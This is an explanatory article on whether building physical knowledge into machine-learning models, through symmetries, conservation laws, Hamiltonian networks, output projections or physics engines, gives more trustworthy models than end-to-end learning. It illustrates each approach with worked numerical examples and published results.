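# Built-in physical knowledge and end-to-end learning: which gives more trustworthy models

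## What an inductive bias is and where prior knowledge enters a model

Machine-learning models now forecast the weather, estimate the forces between atoms and generate video of moving objects. Physicists already know laws that a correct answer in these fields must satisfy, so an engineer can build some of that knowledge into the model, such as a symmetry, a conservation law or a whole physics engine, which is software that computes how bodies move and collide from explicit equations. The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which the engineer trains one model from raw input to final output, with no hand-designed steps in between, and the model has to find the regularities in the data. Researchers disagree about which approach gives more trustworthy models. The disagreement starts from the fact that examples alone never determine what a model will predict for an input it has not seen.

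### How training works, and what it leaves open

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that bring the formula's outputs close to a set of examples. Suppose someone measures the force needed to hold a spring at stretches of 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, and records 0, 2, 4 and 6 newtons. The simplest model is F = wx, with the single parameter w. If w starts at 1, the predictions are 0, 1, 2 and 3 newtons, and the average squared error (the loss) is 3.5. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if w changed slightly, finds a slope of −7, and increases w to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.7 and the loss falls to about 0.32. A few more rounds bring w very close to 2. A neural network is trained the same way, but it has millions or billions of parameters, arranged in layers that each pass their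 output to the next.

The line F = 2x fits all four measurements. So does the curve F = 2x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because the extra term is zero at each stretch the experimenter tried. Both therefore have a training loss of exactly zero, but they give different forces at other stretches. At 5 centimetres, the line gives 10 newtons and the curve gives 130. For a spring squeezed by 1 centimetre, the line gives a push of 2 newtons and the curve gives a pull of 22, which is absurd. Further measurements would rule out this curve, but for any finite set of stretches one can write down a new term that is zero at all of them. People choose the line because they expect simple relations or because they know how springs behave, and neither reason comes from the four measurements.

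An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, point out that such a bias need not be explicit and can come from the architecture, an extra penalty during training or a prior probability. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to show how a penalty creates a bias. The model is a sum of terms wⱼxʲ, and the loss includes a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each term, with γ greater than 1 so that higher powers are penalised more. With γ = 2, the penalty is 8 for the spring's straight line and 820 for the wild curve. The learner can still represent the curve, and would move towards it if enough data supported it, but on these four points it strongly favours the line.

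### Why no learner can do without a bias

Tom Mitchell made the general argument in a 1980 Rutgers University technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner with no bias keeps every rule consistent with its examples and ranks none above the others. For any case it has not seen, each of these rules can be paired with another that disagrees on that case and agrees everywhere else. The rules therefore split evenly on every new case, and the learner can only repeat the examples it was given.

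*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) includes a toy problem small enough to count every possible labelling. Bowls of oatmeal differ in three yes-or-no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not), so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or not. After six kinds have been tasted, four labellings still fit the results. Each untasted kind is tasty in two of these and not tasty in the other two.

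Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into the no-free-lunch theorem. If we score a learner only on examples it has not seen, count each answer as right or wrong, and average over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning algorithm does equally well. With two possible labels, that means 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Cross-validation, which picks the candidate model with the lowest error on held-back data, therefore has the same average accuracy as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the highest.

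The no-free-lunch result depends on averaging over every possible labelling with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting assumes the past carries no information about the future, so it is unsurprising that all learners fail alike. Wolpert himself denied suggesting that algorithms are equivalent in practice. A weaker result holds without the equal weighting. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So no learner is universal, and each has a bias that suits some problems and not others.

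Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue against the conclusion that every field needs its own specially built model. Almost all the problems in Wolpert's average are patternless. Of all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself, while real datasets compress readily. A flexible learner that favours simple patterns could therefore serve many fields. To test this, they reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still generalised, although the tables have no spatial structure for such a network to exploit. The theorem shows that some bias is necessary, but it doesn't support the claim that the bias has to be physics.

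A better-matched bias does save data, and a standard bound that Wilson sets out gives an idea of how much. Before training, give each candidate function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to one. For errors measured between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

With δ at 0.05, if the function that training selects had a prior weight of one in a thousand, 1,000 examples keep the last term to about 0.07. If its prior weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, reaching the same value takes roughly 70,000 examples. The bound is an upper limit, and real models often do much better, but it shows how prior knowledge can reduce the data needed by putting more weight on the right answers before training.

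### Symmetries, conservation laws and constraints

A symmetry is a change that leaves something as it was. A plain dinner plate, for example, looks the same after any turn about its centre. A model is equivariant when transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, or f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is the transformation. If a camera draws a box around a face and the face moves left in the frame, the box should move left by the same amount. Invariance is the case in which the output does not change, f(g·x) = f(x), as when the camera reports only whether there is a face in the picture. A model of molecules needs both properties, because rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same but rotates the forces on its atoms.

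Under a conservation law, the total of some quantity in a closed system stays constant. If you pour a jug of water into several glasses without spilling any, the total amount of water stays the same. Energy and momentum are conserved in the same way.

Engineers can impose such knowledge strictly, as a hard constraint, or less strictly, as a soft constraint. A hard constraint is a condition that every output meets because of how the model is built. A soft constraint is a condition that training encourages, through a penalty or through the data, but that outputs may still break.

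### Five places where knowledge can enter

One example can illustrate all five. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to combine data with prior knowledge, mentions models of lakes, in which denser water must lie below lighter water. Suppose a network has to predict water density at each depth from recent weather.

The least intrusive way to add prior knowledge is through the training data. Engineers can run a physical simulation of the lake and add the results to the real measurements or, in problems with a symmetry, add transformed copies of the training examples (data augmentation). Neither method changes what the network can output. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, therefore does not count knowledge in the data as a constraint. Under the definition above, it is a weak,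 soft constraint.

Knowledge built into the architecture restricts the functions that the network can represent. The lake network could output a density for the surface and a non-negative increase for each layer below. Adding these up gives a profile that never gets lighter with depth, even before training. Similarly, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and so assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A message-passing network for graphs gives an answer that does not depend on how anyone numbers the nodes. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on such choices, stresses that a matching architecture can give exact guarantees that no amount of training data could. In practice, the guarantee depends on the implementation. Convolutional networks lose some of their equivariance when they resample an image onto a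 coarser grid, and Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which lack the convolutional constraint, can end up more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks.

A third way to add prior knowledge is through the training loss. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general form of this loss as a weighted sum of the ordinary error on labelled examples, a regularisation term and a knowledge term that measures how badly the outputs violate a known rule. For the lake, the knowledge term could add up every amount by which a layer is denser than the one beneath it. Computing this term requires no measured densities, so it can use days when nobody sampled the water. Physics-informed neural networks also take this approach, penalising departures from a differential equation.

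An engineer can also put a simulator inside the system. The equations of heat flow then run each time the system makes a prediction, and the network supplies what they miss, for instance by learning the systematic gap between simulated and measured temperatures. A system in which explicit equations do part of the computation and a trained network does the rest is a hybrid model. (The survey by von Rueden and colleagues has no separate heading for this. It files simulation mostly under training data, but a simulator that has to run at every prediction is a working part of the model.)

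Prior knowledge can also enter at the last stage, the output. Software can check each predicted profile against the density rule and discard or flag those that fail, or repair them by sorting the densities so that the heaviest water is at the bottom. A repair that always runs makes the rule a hard constraint on the final result, but the network may still have learned nothing about why water settles in layers.

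The prognostics review uses "inductive bias" only for knowledge built into the architecture, and uses "observational bias" for knowledge in the data and "learning bias" for knowledge in the training procedure. Here, "inductive bias" covers all three. A stricter constraint is not always more useful. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) found a workable way to force a network's outputs to satisfy given conditions. They expected it to work better than penalizing violations, but reported that it did no better.

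### What "trustworthy" means here

Trust is a vague term, so it helps to define it by four properties that an outsider can measure. First, a model should obey known constraints, and we can record how often and by how much its outputs violate them. Second, it should behave sensibly out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike its training data. For example, we can train the lake model on mild summers, test it on a heatwave and see how fast the error grows. Third, it should need less data, which we can check by plotting error against the number of training examples. Fourth, people should be able to check the model by comparing parts of its computation with a known equation, testing them separately or proving something about them. Von Rueden and colleagues give similar reasons for adding knowledge to models: too few examples, outputs that violate natural laws, and a need for models that people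 can interpret.

A model can have one of these properties without the others, or without being accurate. For example, a spring model that predicts zero force at every stretch conserves energy, needs no data, and is very easy to check, but it is useless because real springs pull back when stretched.

### Three positions, and what they share

Those who favour built-in knowledge argue that a known law belongs in the architecture or in a physics engine, because the model then obeys it by construction and needs no data to learn it. Those who favour end-to-end learning argue that general methods, given enough data and computing power, learn what they need and outperform hand-built structure. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" made this view famous. Others take a middle position and would keep the model flexible, supplying the knowledge through penalties, augmented data or corrections after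 training.

Researchers still debate whether to build physical knowledge into models or let them learn end to end. One case is interatomic potentials, the functions that molecular simulations use to compute energy from the positions and elements of atoms. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives high priority to the question of whether research money should go into architectures with more physics in them or into larger models and datasets. In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues had already called the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning a false one.

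Nearly every model labelled "end-to-end" keeps some built-in structure. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every time step. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) notes that attention, the central operation in the transformers behind current language models, is equivariant to reordering its inputs. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists the loss, the activation functions, the optimiser and the preparation of the data as further sources of assumptions, and concludes that every model has some bias and researchers can only choose which.

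Even a choice that looks like a minor technical detail can determine what kind of law a network learns. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions accurately, but its internal representations showed no trace of the law of gravitation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received its coordinates. The earlier team had divided them into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the model began with no information about which points were close together in space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. They then varied how much of the past path the network received. With a long window, it fitted an ellipse to the whole past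 path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they limited the window to the immediate past, it came to represent forces, as in Newton's account, where the next position follows from the last two if the time step is short.

Liu and colleagues used a very simple test bed (one planet and a fixed sun in two dimensions), and they knew which law they hoped to find. Choosing an inductive bias well is harder when nobody knows the law. Picking an architecture or training method to suit a dataset is still largely trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

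## The case for building known laws into the architecture

In many physical problems, people already know part of the answer. For instance, they know without a dataset that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, argued for building such symmetries into a network's layers, and built image classifiers to show that this works. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, turned the idea into a general programme. They followed the mathematician Felix Klein, who in 1872 organised the competing geometries of his time by the transformations that leave each one's properties unchanged. They thought that deep learning had a similar jumble of architectures, and that an engineer could derive the most successful ones, including convolutional networks and transformers, from the symmetries of the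 data.

One argument for building known laws into the architecture is that it gives a guarantee. A proof about the architecture covers every input, including those unlike the training data, whereas a test set covers only the inputs it includes. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (Lengyel and van Gemert, 2021) describes a "hard generalization guarantee" to all the transformations the architecture is designed to handle. This guarantee is narrow because it only ties the answer for one input to the answers for its transformed copies, so a rotation-invariant model that gets a molecule's energy wrong will get it wrong by the same amount in every orientation.

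The other argument is that a model with the law built in has less to learn. Bronstein and colleagues first explain why learning is hard without such help. Suppose we know only that a function is smooth, meaning its output never changes faster than its input. With d inputs, the signs of the inputs divide the space into 2ᵈ regions, and a smooth function can have a small bump in each region that points either up or down. We can't predict one bump from another, so a learner needs examples from most of the regions. Ten inputs give 1,024 regions, but a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and no dataset could cover 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. Known structure reduces the number of possibilities. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, describe learning as narrowing down a set of candidate functions, and an equivariant model starts with a smaller set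 because it excludes every function that breaks the symmetry.

Symmetries differ in how much they reduce the number of distinct regions. The four quarter turns of an image reduce it by a factor of about four, which makes no practical difference when the number is 2⁷⁸⁴. Bronstein and colleagues therefore pair symmetry with a second principle, scale separation, which roughly means that a model can work out local detail and then combine it into larger patterns.

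### Equivariant layers, and why a stack of them stays equivariant

An ordinary convolutional layer multiplies its filter's numbers by the pixels underneath at each position in an image and adds up the results, which gives a grid of numbers called a feature map. If the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, but if the image rotates, the feature map generally does not rotate with it. For example, a filter with +1 on the left and −1 on the right responds strongly to a vertical edge between a bright area and a dark one. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, so both halves of the filter cover the same mixture of pixels and the response is zero.

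Cohen and Welling's remedy was to apply each filter in all four orientations at every position. The layer then produces four feature maps per filter, and a quarter turn of the image moves the edge's response from one map to the next. In symbols, the response for a transformation g (a shift combined with a turn) is the overlap between the image f and the filter ψ after g has moved the filter:

[f⋆ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

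If a transformation u moves the image, the image's value at pixel y becomes f(u⁻¹y). Substituting y = uz turns the sum into Σ_z f(z) ψ(g⁻¹uz), which is the original response at u⁻¹g, so the new feature map is the old one moved by u. The substitution works because a quarter turn maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself. A 45-degree turn doesn't, and Cohen and Welling acknowledged that their method handles only discrete sets of transformations, such as quarter turns.

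The reason a whole network inherits the property takes one line. If f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, then

f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)),

and the same step works for a third layer, a fourth and so on. A single layer that breaks the rule ruins the chain, so Cohen and Welling had to check every kind of layer that modern networks use. Functions that act on each number separately pass, since it makes no difference whether we change the numbers first or move them first. An added constant passes only if all four orientations of a filter share it. Pooling, which replaces each number by the largest in its neighbourhood, also passes, but if the network then keeps only every second pixel, the result is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels.

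They tested the design on 62,000 handwritten digits at random rotations, using 10,000 of them for training. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. Replacing its layers with group convolutions, and halving the number of filters to keep the parameter count about the same, reduced the error to 2.28%. A third version, which discarded the orientation after every layer to make each feature invariant rather than equivariant, misclassified 3.21%. Discarding orientation early loses information about how the parts of a digit face relative to one another.

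The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are harder to interpret. Photographs are not symmetric under rotation, because cars and horses usually appear upright. Even so, building symmetry under quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network cut its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. Cohen and Welling concluded that a symmetry need not hold fully to be useful. But part of the gain may have come from the modified network's larger internal representation, even though both networks had the same number of parameters. Data augmentation also closed most of the gap. When both networks were also trained on flipped and slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the error was 5.61% for the original and 4.94% for the modified network.

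Exact equivariance limits how an engineer can design a network. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) presents Kondor and Trivedi's theorem that a network is equivariant to a group of transformations if and only if it has a convolutional structure. A group is a set of transformations that contains every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. Lengyel and van Gemert point out that group convolutions also need extra parameters and computing power.

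Some networks learn symmetries that were not built in. Cohen and Welling cite Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, had learned representations equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation. They took this as evidence that equivariance is a good bias for image networks. A supporter of end-to-end learning could just as well cite it as evidence that equivariance need not be built in, although a symmetry learned from data is not guaranteed to hold.

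### Forces as the gradient of a learned energy

Conservation of energy needs a different mechanism. A force is conservative if it is the negative gradient of an energy, meaning that it always points downhill on an energy landscape and is stronger where the slope is steeper. A model of atoms can have this property by design. The network takes the positions x of the atoms and outputs a single number, the energy E(x), and software differentiates that number to get the forces, F = −∇E. The work that the forces do as the atoms move from arrangement a to arrangement b is then

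W = ∫ F·dx = −∫ ∇E·dx = E(a) − E(b).

If the atoms return to where they started, a and b are the same and the work is zero. The derivation requires E to be smooth and to have one value for each arrangement, but not to be accurate, so it holds even for a network with random weights.

The alternative is a direct-force model, in which the network outputs the forces itself. This saves the differentiation, but nothing then requires the forces to match any energy. A small example shows what can go wrong. A ball on a flat table is attached to the centre by a spring of stiffness k, so the true force at position (x, y) is −k(x, y). Suppose that the model adds a small error, ε(−y, x), which points sideways, around the centre. On a counterclockwise circle of radius r, the error has size εr and always points along the direction of travel. Over one circuit of length 2πr it does work

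εr × 2πr = 2πεr².

A circular orbit on this spring has kinetic energy ½kr² and potential energy ½kr², or kr² in total. Each turn therefore adds a fraction 2πε/k of the orbit's energy. With ε = 0.01k, the force is wrong by 1% at every point, but the ball gains about 6.3% of its energy per turn and doubles its energy in about 11 turns.

An error of the same size in a learned energy is much less harmful. If the network learns a stiffness of 1.01k, the force is again wrong by 1% everywhere, and the ball circles about 0.5% too fast. But it gains no energy from turn to turn, because the force is still the slope of an energy landscape. Average force error, the usual measure of accuracy, is the same for both models, so it doesn't show this difference. In simulations of real molecules, the energy does sometimes drift when a model predicts forces directly.

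The same construction can also provide symmetry. If the energy is invariant to a rotation R, so that E(Rx) = E(x), then differentiating both sides gives ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x). The forces are therefore equivariant, meaning they rotate with the molecule, and the model needs no separate constraint to ensure this.

### Projecting the output onto a constraint

Some laws relate a model's outputs to each other, and the simplest way to enforce them is to correct the outputs. Suppose 10 litres of water per second enter a junction and leave through three pipes, and a network predicts flows of 3.2, 4.1 and 3.0, for a total of 10.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9, which add up to 10. This corrected prediction is the projection of the original onto the constraint, meaning the closest triple with the right total.

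If the true flows also add up to 10, the correction cannot increase the total squared error. Call the prediction p, the corrected version q and the truth t. The correction p − q has the same value in every component (0.1 here). The difference q − t adds up to zero, since q and t have the same total. Multiplying the two component by component and summing therefore gives zero, which means that they are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem,

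‖p − t‖² = ‖p − q‖² + ‖q − t‖²,

so the error after the correction is at most the error before it. For example, if the true flows are 3.0, 4.2 and 2.8, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06. The reduction of 0.03 is exactly the squared size of the correction, so a network that already comes close to satisfying the constraint has little to gain. The proof also covers only the total. In this example the error in the middle pipe doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

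Moving a prediction to the nearest state that obeys a known law cannot increase its squared error if the allowed states form a flat surface, such as a plane. The same holds for any convex set, such as the states in which no flow is negative. It can fail when the allowed states form a curved surface, as they usually do when the energy of a moving body is fixed. For example, if the allowed states form a circle of radius 1, the true state is (1, 0) and the prediction is (−0.1, 0), then the nearest allowed state is (−1, 0), and moving the prediction there raises the squared error from 1.21 to 4.

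### How much data a symmetry saves

A similar proof applies to symmetry. Averaging a trained model's answers over all the copies of an input produced by a finite group, such as the four quarter turns, makes the result exactly invariant. (For an equivariant output, each answer is turned back before averaging.) Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, showed that this averaging is also a projection, but of functions instead of lists of flows. Every function is the sum of a symmetric part, which averaging leaves unchanged, and a remainder, which averages to zero. If the true function is symmetric and every orientation of an input is equally likely, averaging lowers the squared test error of any predictor, including a neural network, by exactly the mean square of the remainder. For example, if the true function is x² and a model has learned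 x² + 0.5x, averaging its answers for x and −x removes the 0.5x.

Earlier theory had mostly supplied upper limits on the error of symmetric models. As Elesedy and Zaidi note, a lower limit on paper is compatible with no benefit in practice, because ordinary training might find a symmetric solution unaided. They calculated the benefit exactly for one simple case, linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of d inputs. They assumed that the true relationship is linear and exactly symmetric, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that each measurement contains random noise of variance σ². With n examples, where n is greater than d + 1, making the fitted model invariant reduces its expected error by

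σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here dim A is the number of independent ways in which the weights could break the symmetry.

Suppose that a quantity depends on ten sensor readings and that their order makes no difference. All ten weights must then be equal, which removes nine of the ten free parameters, so dim A is 9. With noise of variance 1 and 31 examples, an ordinary least-squares fit has an expected error of 10/20 = 0.5 on top of the noise. Replacing each fitted weight with the average of all ten reduces this error by 9/20 = 0.45, to 0.05. The ordinary fit would need 211 examples to reach the same error. A weaker symmetry reduces the error less. If the answer stays the same when the first reading changes sign, the first weight must be zero, dim A is 1, and the error falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

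More data shrinks the benefit in absolute terms. With 1,011 examples, the error in the sensor problem is 0.01 for the ordinary model and 0.001 for the symmetric one. The symmetric model's error is still ten times smaller, but both errors may now be too small to matter. The number of transformations in the group is also a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Ten readings have 3,628,800 possible orderings, but the ten cyclic shifts (moving every reading along by some number of places) give the same benefit because they already force all the weights to be equal.

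For more flexible models, the size of the group matters more. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) analyses kernel methods, which predict the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. A kernel that treats all transformed copies of an input alike performs as if it had more examples, by a factor that approaches the number of transformations in the group as the data grow. The four quarter turns, for example, would make 1,000 images worth up to 4,000. Under the same assumptions and with enough data, no other method can improve on this factor in the worst case. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the theory to infinite groups, such as all rotations, and to inputs on many more curved spaces. An infinite group can lower the dimension of the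 problem. For instance, a function on the plane that does not change under any rotation depends only on the distance from the centre, so a learner needs one coordinate instead of two.

These theorems support giving a model the symmetry, but they don't show that it has to come from the architecture. Elesedy and Zaidi's calculation compares a fitted model with its own average, and they point out that averaging predictions over random transformations at test time should help whenever the target is invariant. The case for special layers is therefore partly that they take less computation. Exact averaging over the orderings of ten identical atoms takes more than 3.6 million runs of the model, while an architecture whose output doesn't depend on the ordering needs only one.

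The best-known practical example is NequIP, an interatomic potential published by Batzner and colleagues in 2022. It combines equivariant layers with forces computed from a learned energy, and they reported that it needed far less training data than earlier potentials. Brehmer and colleagues list it among many studies, in fields from particle physics to medical imaging, in which equivariance improved accuracy, data efficiency or robustness. Most such results compare complete models that differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the symmetry. Later studies have tested whether the gain in data efficiency lasts as data and computing power increase.

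### Hamiltonian neural networks

The same difficulty arose with a well-known attempt to build in conservation of energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, drew on a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics in which one function, the Hamiltonian H, determines all the motion. For most simple systems, H is the total energy, written in terms of positions q and momenta p. The equations of motion are

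dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the equations of motion gives two terms that cancel, so H stays constant. The system therefore moves along a contour line of H, just as a walker following a contour on a map stays at the same height. For a mass on a spring, with the mass and spring constant both set to 1, H is (q² + p²)/2 and the contours are circles.

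A Hamiltonian neural network outputs the energy H, which software differentiates to obtain the system's rates of change. Training compares these rates with measured ones, so nobody has to measure the energy. *A Lyapunov stability proof and a port-Hamiltonian physics-informed neural network* (2025) describes a more general form, in which the rates of change are J∇H and a second network can learn the matrix J. H still stays constant as long as J is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry.

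Greydanus and colleagues compared their design with a plain network that outputs the rates of change directly. For the simulated spring and pendulum, they trained on just 25 noisy trajectories of 30 observations each. The table gives the test loss (the error in the rates of change at single moments) and the mean squared error in the energy over a longer simulated run. All values are in thousandths, and lower is better.

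| Task | Test loss, plain | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum from images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

On the ideal spring, the two networks fit the data equally well, but the plain network's energy error is more than 400 times larger. In simulation its orbit spirals, as in the example of the ball on the table. The difference in energy error is much smaller for the ideal pendulum. On the real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction, the Hamiltonian network has almost three times the test loss because it cannot represent friction. Greydanus and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation. Neither network modelled the chaotic motion of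 three orbiting bodies well, although the Hamiltonian network again had a far smaller energy error.

### What the Hamiltonian design actually contributes

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, asked which part of the design produces the improvement. They compared Hamiltonian neural networks with a baseline neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change of a system's state, which a numerical solver then adds up over time. They trained both on simulated pendulums that conserve energy exactly and are made of rigid links or springs, then ran each model forward for 20 times the length of its training trajectories.

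They looked at energy first. The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion more accurately and had smaller energy errors, but a neural ODE with equally accurate trajectories had energy errors just as small. The Hamiltonian networks' greater accuracy is consistent with the ideal spring results, where the two networks had equal test losses. Those losses measured single moments in noisy data, and networks with similar losses can still produce very different trajectories over long runs.

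A Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned energy, not the true energy. Training matches only the slopes of the two energy functions, and small errors in slope can add up. If the learned slope is too steep by 0.01 per unit of distance, the two energies differ by 1 after 100 units. In the experiments, the true energy drifted steadily for both kinds of model.

Exact conservation could still be valuable in very long simulations, such as those of molecules. Gruver and colleagues prove that if a model's rates of change are never wrong by more than δ, and the motion stays in a bounded region, the energy error grows at most in proportion to time. Under the same conditions, a Hamiltonian network's energy error cannot exceed δ times the distance between the starting state and the current one, provided that the bound δ also holds along the straight line between them and the solver is accurate.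 Its drift therefore has a fixed limit, however long the simulation lasts. A plain network's drift has no such limit, as the ball on the table shows. The steady drift in the experiments suggests that the runs were too short to reach the limit, or that the models' errors grew as they left familiar states.

Next they tested a subtler property of Hamiltonian motion, that it preserves volume in the space of possible states. They added a penalty that pushed the neural ODE towards this. Even at the best setting, the penalty made almost no difference to accuracy, and in some systems the models that preserved volume more closely predicted worse.

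A much simpler change did help. Velocity is by definition the rate of change of position, but a plain neural ODE has to learn this from data and gets it slightly wrong. Gruver and colleagues built this relation in, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. This second-order neural ODE closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian networks without conserving anything. On the spring pendulums, it did as well as they did or slightly better.

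Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on pendulums made of rigid links, where the state consists of angles. Gruver and colleagues think the network learns the energy more easily than the accelerations because, in angles, the energy has a fairly short formula and the accelerations have a long one. The pattern did not hold on two of three further systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, where the plain neural ODE beat both of its rivals. They suspect that Hamiltonian networks are difficult to train on such systems.

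These results weaken the claim that built-in conservation explains the accuracy of Hamiltonian networks, but not the claim that built-in knowledge leaves less to learn. Models with the physical relation "velocity is the rate of change of position" built in did better than those without it. This assumption is less restrictive than conservation of energy and holds for far more systems, including those with friction.

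The difference was clearest on simulated robots. Gruver and colleagues trained the models on 40,000 three-step snippets from MuJoCo, a physics engine, and tested them on runs of 200 steps. Motors add energy to these robots, and contact with the ground removes it. The Hamiltonian networks fit even the training data poorly and did worse than the plain neural ODE on every robot. The second-order version, whose one assumption still held, did best.

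## The case for putting a physics engine inside the system

The physics engine MuJoCo can simulate the motors and ground contact that Hamiltonian networks handled badly, because its programmers wrote explicit rules for them. An engineer can build such an engine, or some of its equations, into the system and use the network to supply what is missing, such as a description of the scene or a correction for unmodelled forces.

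### What an engine does in one time step

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, describe the core of a physics engine as an update rule that takes the complete state of the world at one moment and computes the complete state a fraction of a second later. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a trajectory.

The state is a list of objects, each with a position, velocity, mass and shape. At every step the engine checks which objects touch or overlap, works out the forces at those contacts, and adds gravity and any other forces. It then moves everything forward by a short time Δt:

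new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × Δt
new position = old position + new velocity × Δt.

A 1-kilogram ball is 4 centimetres above the floor and falling at 3 metres per second, and the engine uses a time step of a hundredth of a second. In the first step the ball is not touching the floor, so only gravity acts, and the ball drops 3.1 centimetres, leaving a gap of 0.9 centimetres. In the second step the engine again finds no contact and moves the ball down another 3.2 centimetres, which puts it 2.3 centimetres inside the floor. The engine detects the overlap and calculates a contact force only in the third step.

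Engines calculate this force in different ways. Some put a spring between the overlapping objects, while others push them apart directly (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, *Mind Games*, 2017). A spring of 10,000 newtons per metre would push the ball up with about 230 newtons and slow it to 1 metre per second within one step. Real floors are much stiffer than that. But if the programmer makes the spring ten times stiffer and keeps the same time step, the ball, which arrived at 3.2 metres per second, leaves the floor at almost 20, so the simulation has created energy. A shorter time step would fix this but require more computation. An engine therefore does not guarantee conservation of energy in the way that a Hamiltonian network does, even though its equations come from Newton.

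In a stack of blocks, each contact force depends on the others, so the engine has to solve for all of them together. Ullman and colleagues list several shortcuts that video game engines use to reduce computation. The engines never update walls and floors, they put objects at rest to "sleep" until something hits them, and they often replace a complicated shape with a simple box when checking for collisions.

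### Do people predict by simulation?

Part of the case for engines comes from psychology. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that runs a few rough simulations of a scene and combines the outcomes. They asked 13 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each of 60 ten-block towers would fall. They then ran an ordinary physics engine on the same towers many times, each time shifting the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and adding very small pushes.

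The average share of blocks that fell in these noisy runs had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simulations without the noise had a correlation of only 0.64. One tower stands in the noiseless simulation but falls in almost every noisy one, and people rated it among the least stable.

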